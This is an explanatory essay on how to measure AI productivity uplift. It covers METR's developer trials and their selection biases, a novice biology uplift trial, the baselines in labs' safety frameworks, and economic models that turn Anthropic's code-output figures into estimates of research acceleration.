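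A different unit could have hidden the slowdown. Developers produced 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work on the tasks with AI, so a company that counted lines would have reported a substantial gain from the same trial.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers relied on AI too optimistically, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors have. The slowdown was larger on the tasks that developers knew best. The same tools might well have sped up a newcomer, or anyone starting a small project from scratch, and the researchers warn against applying the result to such cases. The trial measured one kind of expert using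 the tools of early 2025, and the researchers expected better models to change the result.

### The follow-up of February 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025. By then, many developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can work through a task with little supervision. METR (2026) published results for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

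| Group | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The returning developers seem to have gone from a clear slowdown to a speedup, but six of the original 16 are missing from the second figure. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year earlier, but calls its data "very weak evidence" of how much more.

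METR's main concern is that some people and tasks were left out before random assignment. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. The people who expect the most from AI have the most reason to decline. If they are right, the trial lost those who gain the most from AI, and the measured speedup is too small.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has two tasks like those and eight others that take two hours with or without AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 hours with AI, a speedup of 2.8x. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show no speedup.

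METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI. The cut therefore probably added to the refusals and biased the estimated speedup further downward. It also makes the two trials harder to compare, since some of the new refusals may be due to the lower pay rather than the better tools.

The study also lost tasks after random assignment, because some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI. One developer finished none of these. If developers gave up on the longest tasks, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is, which again shrinks the measured speedup.

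Running several agents at once also makes time hard to record, because a developer often works on something else while an agent is busy. Logging the whole wait as time spent on the agent's task overstates the time with AI and understates the speedup. Leaving out the minutes spent checking on the agent has the opposite effect. METR considers the recorded times unreliable for these developers. Differences in quality could also bias the speedup in either direction, since some developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

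METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speedup. That is likely, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and in the first trial they were wrong even about whether it helped. Developers who refuse to do a task by hand expect AI to speed it up a lot, but nobody has measured the actual gain on those tasks. People may also avoid working without AI because they find it tedious. One participant from the first trial was torn about returning because "I really like using AI!" Still, developers turned down paid work on their own projects, which suggests that the tools are worth something, though it doesn't show how much time they save.

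### When people will not work without AI

This kind of trial works less well as AI improves. As the gains grow, fewer people will agree to work without AI, and those who do will mostly be people who gain little from it. A trial could keep finding small effects while the real effect was growing. Eventually nobody would volunteer, and nobody could observe T₀ for these workers.

Even developers who agree to work without AI may be slower than they would be in a world without it. After a year of delegating to agents, they may be out of practice, and their projects may contain a lot of code that they didn't write and don't know well. That would make the measured T₀ too long and the estimated speedup too large, the opposite of the error that refusals cause.

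METR is considering several changes to the design, each with a drawback. Shorter experiments with higher pay could win back some of the people who refused. Researchers could set the tasks themselves so that developers can't withhold any, but those tasks would be less realistic than work developers choose for themselves. Researchers could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but anyone who dreads months without AI would be even less likely to join. Such a trial would also need more people to detect the same effect, because differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out.

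### Estimating the missing time

In one analysis, METR also tried to estimate the time work would have taken without AI instead of observing it. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model used a condensed version of each transcript to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful output by hand. METR worked out the time actually spent by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Dividing the estimated time by the actual time gave factors of about 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person.

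The numerator of that ratio is the model's guess. METR compared the model's estimates with 34 estimates by staff and found them usually within a factor of two to three, and mostly higher. But the staff were guessing too, mostly about their own sessions, and nobody had timed the same work without AI. If the model's estimate is twice the true time without AI, an apparent speedup of 1.5x is really a slowdown, at 0.75x.

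Transcripts also have the opposite selection problem from the trial, which lost many of the tasks for which people most wanted AI, because they contain only tasks that people chose to give to it. If someone spends four hours coding with AI at 4x and four hours in meetings, they do work that would take 20 hours without AI, a speedup of 2.5x. Amdahl's law gives the same answer if p is coding's share of those 20 hours, 0.8. Using its share of the actual day, 0.5, would give only 1.6x.

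Some of the work would not have happened without AI. In a sample from one staff member, such work accounted for about 47% of the time the tasks were estimated to take without AI, so nearly half of the hours "saved" were hours this person would never have spent. For these reasons, METR treats the factors as soft upper bounds on the real gain.

The analysis captured a gain from parallel work that the trials may have missed. The person with the highest factor kept an average of more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR counts overlapping sessions only once, so parallel work raises the factor. A trial that has developers complete tasks one at a time leaves out this gain.

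Surveys cost even less to run. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how much AI had helped them. The median answer for speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about the value of their work gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. METR expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figures, because people use AI for quick extra tasks that don't matter much.

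Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have corrected for the known bias, or overcorrected for it, or their work may be different. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It found public work for only two of them and judged that both had overstated their gains.

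Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, which falls within the period of the first trial. Developers in that trial believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but measurements showed they worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. The trial doesn't refute the survey, which covered different people and asked about value rather than speed. But the survey answers alone couldn't reveal an error of that size.

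The trial's developers overstated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25/0.84). Dividing the survey's 3x by 1.5 would give 2x, but this correction is poorly supported because it comes from 16 people using much older tools. METR knows of no other study that both asked and measured the same people on the same question.

The survey also suggests a way to bring back a group that works without AI. METR asked people what they would sacrifice to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of their salary. METR gives this figure little weight, partly because the question was hypothetical. A future survey could make the offer real and pay some people to give up their tools for a month. If the payment were high enough, even people who rely heavily on AI might agree, and researchers could observe how they work without it.

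### What the group without AI may use

Researchers who study whether AI could help people make biological weapons can still find a comparison group that works without AI, because beginners don't already use AI for laboratory work and so don't have to give it up. They have to decide what other resources the group may use.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of this kind. The researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. The comparison group could use the internet, including search engines and videos. The other group also had leading large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) from three companies, with the safety filters off. Participants worked on their own for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions,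 on laboratory tasks that together modelled the skills needed to make a virus. The researchers blocked LLMs on the comparison group's computers and network. Four of that group's 76 members still reported occasionally using AI for the study, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no sign of a large effect on completion, but nine successes are too few to rule out that LLMs more than doubled the rate.

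After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that LLMs multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because this analysis was unplanned, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. The LLM group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, although these steps overlap and so aren't independent evidence. On one basic task, it succeeded about six days sooner. These results most plausibly reflect a modest benefit from LLMs in mid-2025.

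Opinions about AI again depended on whether people had used it. During the trial, the internet group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while the group with LLMs came to rate them as less helpful. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource.

Without YouTube, the comparison group would probably have done worse, and the LLMs would have looked more useful. The type of task also matters. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which two groups of novices, of 10 and 47 people, answered questions and did programming tasks on a computer. Such tasks can't show whether someone has the manual skill to carry out an experiment. Hong and colleagues note that the best models already outperformed experts on written biology tests, yet access to them didn't clearly increase completed laboratory work.

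### A fixed year or the latest model

AI companies write comparisons like these into their safety rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at "meaningful counterfactual assistance (relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021)" that enables novices with a basic technical background to create known threats. 2021 is a good baseline year for this purpose because it predates ChatGPT.

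OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties in California and the European Union, keeps the 2021 wording for the middle of its three risk tiers. But the lowest tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", without specifying a year. Search engines now often include AI-written answers, so a model could fit both descriptions if it offered little more than a 2026 search engine but was still far more helpful than the tools of 2021. OpenAI's main framework may soon change, since the company announced in August that it was rewriting it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

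Fixing the year still leaves open how much help is too much. A critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The difference matters because a few novices in Hong and colleagues' trial completed the core tasks without an LLM. A usable threshold would have to specify whose success rate counts, what that rate is without AI, and how far AI must raise it. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Such programmes presumably have trained staff already, so a trial with undergraduates can't test whether a model meets that threshold.

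In other comparisons, the baseline changes as new models appear. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists comparisons between a new model and previously evaluated ones among the common types of assessment. This is often sensible, because if the previous model was safe to release and the new one is barely more capable, the new one probably adds little danger.

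Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total increase. Suppose a company treats a 1.5-fold rise in novices' success rate as meaningful, and each new model raises the rate 1.2-fold over the model before it. No model reaches the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the second model's rate is 1.44 times the rate in the year before the first model, the third's is 1.73 times and the fifth's is 2.49 times. Someone who reads only the model-to-model comparisons will see no point at which the danger became serious.

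A real trial comparing a model with its predecessor could easily miss the difference between them. In a study the size of Hong and colleagues', even a 2.5-fold difference would fall within the uncertainty. Five such trials in a row, one for each new model, could all find no significant difference.

Competitors' actions can also move the baseline. Under the Preparedness Framework, if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards. It must first judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The threshold for a dangerous model would still refer to 2021, but the safeguards OpenAI requires could change in response to other developers' releases.

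A fixed baseline, by contrast, shows how much AI has changed the danger in total, but not how much the next release will add to what people can already get. To decide whether to release a model, a company needs to know what is available today, which is why Google DeepMind also considers other companies' public models. If companies published both comparisons, readers could see when a release adds little to a danger that AI has already increased a lot.

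Fixed baselines also get harder to recreate over time. Uplift measured against Anthropic's example baseline for novel weapons, a world with the best models of 2023, excludes any help those models already gave, but a company that has kept them can at least give them to a comparison group. Nobody can recreate the internet of 2021. Hong and colleagues' participants used the internet of 2025 with LLMs blocked, which may be the closest substitute available, but websites and videos have also improved since 2021. If those improvements helped the comparison group, the trial will have understated the uplift relative to 2021.

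## When AI changes which work gets done: old tasks, new tasks and value

A trial that assigns tasks at random keeps the list of tasks fixed. Outside a trial, people with AI also change what they work on, because AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. A May 2026 METR note separates three measures of uplift, which are equal if people keep doing the same mix of work but can differ greatly if that mix changes.

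Uplift on old tasks starts from the work someone did in a typical day before AI, and divides the time it took then by the time it would take with AI. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work the person does in a typical day now. Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI divided by the value of a day's work without it, with the person free to choose the mix of tasks in both cases. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, a companion to METR's note, give the formulas:

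uplift on old tasks = Σ t⁰x⁰ / Σ t¹x⁰

uplift on new tasks = Σ t⁰x¹ / Σ t¹x¹

uplift in value = u(x¹) / u(x⁰)

Here t⁰ and t¹ are the times one unit of a task takes without and with AI, and x⁰ and x¹ are the amounts of the task the person does before and after getting AI. The sums run over all tasks. The function u gives the value of the whole day's work, for example in profit or papers produced.

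### An engineer's eight-hour day

In METR's example, a software engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours writing pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work, and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

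The old day's work took 8 hours and would take 6 with AI, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or +33%. The new day's work takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or +50%. The uplift in value is between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. METR assumes in its charts that value is √(documents × pull requests), which rises from 4 to 5.66, or +41%. If every pull request needed its own document, the engineer would write five and a third of each, and all three measures would be +33%.

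In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The value function is the same, but the measures differ more from each other.

| Measure | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Uplift in value | +41% | +124% |
| Uplift on new tasks | +50% | +200% |

An engineer with this value function always splits the day equally between the two kinds of work. The uplift on old tasks is then the harmonic mean of the two speedups, the uplift in value is the geometric mean, and the uplift on new tasks is the arithmetic mean. If AI made pull requests 20 times as fast, the uplift would be 1.9x on old tasks, 4.5x in value and 10.5x on new tasks. With even faster pull requests, the uplift on new tasks could grow without limit, but the uplift on old tasks would stay below 2x because the documents would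 still take four hours, as in Amdahl's law.

### Why the order holds, and when it fails

METR's general result is that the uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks. The second version of the example shows why the lower bound holds. With AI, the old tasks take 4.8 hours, so the engineer could fill the day by doing 1.67 times as much of everything. That would be worth 67% more, and the engineer will choose a different mix only if it is worth at least as much, so the value must rise by at least 67%.

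The value of the engineer's daily work can have tripled at most. Before AI, the new tasks would have taken 24 hours, so the engineer could have done a third of them in an eight-hour day. The engineer preferred the old mix of tasks, so it must have been worth at least a third as much as the new one.

Economists use the same argument for the cost of living. An index that follows the price of last year's shopping basket overstates the rise in the cost of living because it misses the savings people make by switching to whatever has become cheaper, while an index based on this year's basket understates it. METR traces the result to the economist Alexander Konüs, who showed in 1924 that the true change lies between the two. In METR's version, hours replace prices and the working day replaces the household budget.

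The proof assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and know how much AI helps with each one. It also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If a company can use only a limited amount of additional work, the value of the work may rise by less than the uplift on old tasks.

Mistaken beliefs can reverse the order. Suppose the engineer in the first version wrongly thinks that AI speeds up documents, and so spends seven hours on documents and one on pull requests. The uplift is still 33% on old tasks but only 12.5% on new tasks, and the value of the day's work falls by 6%. METR's first trial showed that such mistakes are realistic. People may also spend time learning to use AI, which can be sensible even when it lowers today's output.

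### Work done only because it became cheap

METR calls something a "Cadillac task" if a person does it only because AI has made it take so little effort. Cunningham and Whitfill give the example of one of them, who began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which is an enormous uplift on new tasks. But he had built almost no apps before, even after earlier AI tools had cut the effort, so the apps can't have been worth much to him.

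METR works through a similar case in its survey of technical workers. Suppose an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. The week's work would then have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours without AI, a 3.9x uplift on new tasks. The academic didn't build the site when it would have taken 120 hours but did when it took 4, so it is worth somewhere between 4 and 120 hours of their other work. If it is worth 10 hours, the uplift in value is (36 + 10)/40, or 1.15x.

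Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks help explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while national productivity grows only modestly.

Broad task categories can hide the same problem. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by around 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of the work in O*NET, a standard American list of occupational tasks, when tasks are weighted by wages. They used a language model to estimate that Claude cut task time by 80%, a 5x speedup. The gain is then roughly 0.11 × ln 5. The logarithm comes from assuming that people keep spending the same share of their time on these tasks.

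METR thinks this estimate is more likely too high than too low, although it seems to be a lower bound because O*NET describes jobs as they were before AI, so it covers only old tasks. One O*NET task covers all kinds of memos, invoices and letters, and people can give Claude the memos it is good at and write more of those. The 5x speedup applies to the documents people chose to give Claude, while the 11% covers all documents in the category.

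### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives two baselines for its 8x figure. The introduction compares engineers' current output with their output in 2021–2025. The main text compares code merged per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the daily amount in 2024. The two ratios should differ, because Anthropic reports that output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose in 2025.

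The choice of baseline makes a fairly small difference. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who analysed the figure, puts output in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the earlier level. Even if all of 2025 had been that high, an equally weighted average of the years would be 1.3 times the 2024 level, and the 8x would become about 6x against that average. The better baseline is 2024, because engineers were already using Claude to run code in 2025.

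The 8x figure also depends on the number of contributors. Kwa notes that it is the ratio of total code per contributor, so a few people running many agents could raise it without much change for the median engineer. Anthropic counts anyone who contributed code in the past twelve months. Salespeople who start to code will probably lower the average, and it will rise if occasional contributors stop. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, so a changing workforce can't be the whole explanation.

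Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and calls the 8x figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also describes work that wouldn't have happened without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so a calculation of uplift on new tasks would count the fixes as four years of work. They were probably worth less than that to Anthropic, which had not assigned anyone to spend four years on them. But the reduction in errors still has value, and a task can be useful even if nobody would have spent that long on it without AI.

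### The poll of 130 researchers

The same essay reports a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4x as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as with no AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

With those last words, the question is about something close to old tasks, so if people answered accurately, 4x is a lower bound on the gain in value. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, in which case 4x is an upper bound. Anthropic expects the true figure for March was somewhat lower than 4x, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

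### From 8x code to 2.8x research

Kwa asked how much more research Anthropic's staff must be doing if they produce eight times as much code. The simplest version of the model treats research output Y as a combination of code C and everything else N, such as thinking, writing and meetings:

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. The exponent β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at 50%. Code output rises by a factor of 8, and Kwa assumes AI doesn't help with the rest of the work, so N stays the same. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83.

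Kwa's model uses the same value function as METR's example of the engineer, but with an 8x speedup instead of 5x. The uplift would be 1.8x on old tasks and 4.5x on new tasks. A researcher in this model who answered the poll by thinking about current tasks would say something close to 4x, even though the gain in value was only 2.8x. The uplift on old tasks could not reach 4x, because half of the old work takes as long as before. If the poll's respondents answered the question as asked, AI must be speeding up much more of their work than just the coding.

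A weakness of Cobb-Douglas is that it fixes how easily extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore also tried a more general function, known as constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [βC^ρ + (1 − β)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A high σ means that code is a good substitute for other work, and a low σ means that researchers need both. If g is the speedup per hour of coding, M the rise in code output and U the rise in research output, the best division of time gives

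U = [βg^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With σ = 2, for example, U is (g + 1)/2 and g²/U must equal 8, which gives a g of 4.8 and a U of 2.9. Kwa's results for several values of σ are close together:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
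| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If code is a good substitute, researchers shift their time into coding, so part of the 8x comes from extra hours and the speedup per hour is smaller. If it is a poor substitute, they spend less time coding, and 8x would require a very large speedup per hour. The two effects almost cancel out. Kwa shows that they cancel most closely when code output rises by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the method works well for 8x partly by luck.

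The result is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. Kwa keeps this share fixed at 50% but acknowledges substantial uncertainty about it. In the Cobb-Douglas version, a share of 30% gives a gain of 1.9x, and 70% gives 4.3x. Any share below a third puts the gain under 2x, even if every line of the new code is as useful as the old.

### Wordy code and low-value code

AI may help more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, where mistakes matter more. Kwa modelled this by setting the speedup on high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, the speedups are 2.8x on high-stakes code and 22.6x on low-stakes code, and research output rises 2.49x. Across the splits Kwa considers plausible, the gain is between 2.33x and 2.66x.

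AI can also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it, and Kwa's central estimate is 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code by the old standard, which lowers the gain in research to between 1.84x and 2.08x.

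Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times. Claude was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and in Kwa's experience the newer models are not much wordier. This is a good argument about wordiness, but a rise in low-value code would fit the same timing, because better agents make more marginal projects practical to attempt.

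Kwa's colleagues at METR have produced plenty of such code, including a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa argues that even this code has a minimum value. Suppose AI makes someone 25 times as fast at writing it. If they choose to spend an hour on it rather than on core code, the result must be worth at least an hour of core work. It would have taken 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an hour spent on core code. This minimum depends on people spending their time sensibly, and Kwa concedes that they may write more code with AI partly because it is fun.

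Nate Rush, one of the researchers on METR's first trial, agreed that a 2x gain was plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the 8x shrinks to about 2.5x. Kwa's formula then gives a gain of only 1.6x.

The gain could also be larger. If AI made the rest of the researchers' work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x. Weighing these possibilities, Kwa thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' output, with a central estimate of about 2.5x.

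### Four meanings of "4x more productive"

Anthropic first published the 4x figure in April 2026, in the system card (the technical report) for Mythos Preview, as the geometric mean of a wide range of answers. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk at Redwood Research, replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He complained that readers could not tell what the 4x referred to, and distinguished four quantities.

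- **Serial labour acceleration** is how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, with no AI, for the company to be as well off as it is now. The speedup applies to everything they do, including meetings and thinking.
- **Parallel labour acceleration** is how many times larger the company would have to be, with similar people and no AI, to be as well off as it is now.
- **Current work acceleration** is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI.
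- **The share of work done by AI** includes measures such as the percentage of lines that AI wrote.

The same factor means very different things under these definitions. A company whose staff work four times as fast gains much more than one with four times the staff, because larger teams need more coordination and some steps must wait for others. Current work acceleration is METR's uplift on new tasks, so work that people do only because AI makes it quick can inflate it. Serial labour acceleration is closer to uplift in value.

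The share of work done by AI is the hardest measure to convert into a speedup. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. If people wrote the other 20% at their old pace and nothing else had changed, output would be five times as high. But Greenblatt had earlier guessed that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets them generate a lot of low-value code with little effort. A reader quoted on Redwood Research's site objected that the quality of merged code would have to fall sharply for that to be true, and that good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge. This objection is somewhat convincing if the low-value code is sloppy, but less so if it is well written for a tool that hardly anyone needs.

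Another reader on Redwood Research's site thought that even the two labour measures were imperfect. For people working at four times their normal speed without AI, code would still take a long time to write compared with other work, so they would write less of it than people with AI do and spend the extra time on other things. This is true, and it makes the question hard for an employee to answer, but it is not a serious problem for the definition, which only requires the company to be equally well off.

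Greenblatt estimated, with low confidence, that Mythos Preview accelerated serial labour by about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. Greenblatt also thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put serial acceleration closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If it really were 4x, Greenblatt would expect AI to automate coding about 1.3 years from now instead of four.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

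Research on AI also needs computing power to run experiments. Greenblatt's rough formula for the speed of AI research and development (R&D) is

R&D speed = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

where the second factor is the growth in computing power available for experiments. If that stays the same, Kwa's 2.83x for researchers becomes 2.83^0.55, or about 1.8x for R&D as a whole.

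Greenblatt adds a second step that Kwa leaves out. About a third of AI progress comes from using more computing power to train models, which faster research doesn't speed up. The multiplier on overall progress is therefore two-thirds of the R&D speed multiplier plus one-third.

| Serial labour acceleration | R&D speed | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.3x | 1.2x |
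| 2.5x (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 2.83x (Kwa's basic model) | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 4x (the poll, read as serial acceleration) | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 2.0x |

Kwa calculates that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of R&D, while Greenblatt estimates about 5.3 times to double overall progress. Greenblatt's figure is more relevant to Anthropic's doubling threshold, which refers to progress in AI capabilities. The exponents behind these estimates are guesses. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and over that range Kwa's 2.83x gives an R&D speed between 1.4x and 2.1x.

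Anthropic's conversion in the system card was very different. It estimated that the pace of its progress would double only with an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had observed. A formula with a single exponent would need an exponent of about 0.19 to match this, and a 4x uplift would then speed up progress by only 1.3x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate if uplift means serial acceleration, and asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it. Greenblatt thought the 40x might make more sense if the survey mostly captured a general impression of usefulness, since a survey score of 40x needn't then mean a real 40x uplift.

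Anthropic described its research in August 2026 as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates fit that description.

### Where Kwa and Greenblatt differ

Kwa and Greenblatt define serial acceleration in nearly the same way, and Kwa borrows Greenblatt's R&D formula, so they disagree about how much more researchers are getting done. Greenblatt wrote before Anthropic published the 8x figure, but timing explains little of the gap between their estimates, because code output was already 5.8 times the baseline in the first quarter of 2026, which gives 2.4x in Kwa's basic model.

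In that model, a gain of 1.55x means either that useful code rose only 2.4-fold or that researchers used to spend about 21% of their time coding. If coding took half their time, Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x requires about a sixfold rise in useful code. So the two could settle much of their dispute by finding out how much of the new code is useful and how much time researchers used to spend coding.

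Anthropic could probably answer both questions. Calendars, editor logs or old surveys would show roughly how much time researchers spent coding in 2024. Measuring the current share would also narrow down σ. To estimate wordiness, engineers could compare old and new code that does the same job. To estimate the share of low-value code, Anthropic could randomly sample changes merged in 2026 and ask team leads how many engineer-hours they would have approved for each in 2024.

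A better survey would also help. METR recommends asking how many months it would have taken, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. It suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who may be less biased than the people doing the work. Greenblatt would rather ask employees who understand the different definitions and have thought about them at length, even if they aren't a representative sample.

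A small outside team has since examined some of Anthropic's internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team found that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

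Running Greenblatt's formula backwards from the central estimate gives a serial labour acceleration of about 4.2x, well above what either Kwa or Greenblatt estimated for the spring. But the low end of METR's range gives 1.2x and the high end nearly 9x, so the assessment is compatible with both estimates.

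## Counting output when later steps set the pace: scientific research

A scientific result usually takes several steps. Someone proposes a hypothesis, tests it, checks the result and writes it up. If a laboratory is already testing hypotheses as fast as it can, AI that doubles the supply of hypotheses won't produce any more results.

### Little's law

In 1961 the operations researcher John Little proved a relation that holds for almost anything that passes through a queue:

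work in progress = throughput × cycle time

Little's law applies to long-run averages, as long as the backlog doesn't grow without limit. A laboratory that averages 20 open hypotheses and finishes ten a month takes an average of two months to finish each one, counting from the day someone proposes it.

Suppose this laboratory's researchers propose ten hypotheses a month and can test ten. With AI, they propose 20 a month, but the equipment can still test only ten, and they test the oldest first.

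| Time since they started using AI | Proposed per month | Tested per month | Backlog | Wait for a new hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 months |
| 6 months | 20 | 10 | 80 | 8 months |
| 1 year | 20 | 10 | 140 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 20 | 10 | 260 | 26 months |

Anyone who counts hypotheses will report a 2x speedup, even though the number of tests per month hasn't changed. After two years, the wait to test a new hypothesis is 13 times as long as before. Software maintainers already have a backlog like this, because AI finds flaws faster than they can fix them.

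The laboratory could keep the wait at two months by discarding ten of the 20 hypotheses each month, and AI might still help if the researchers choose well. If one hypothesis in ten is normally right, the laboratory confirms one a month. If the researchers pick the ten most promising of the 20 and two of those are right, they confirm two a month with the same equipment. A larger supply of ideas can therefore produce more results even when testing is the bottleneck, but readers can't tell from the number of ideas whether this has happened.

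### Seven hours a week and a growing backlog

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and they mostly put that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

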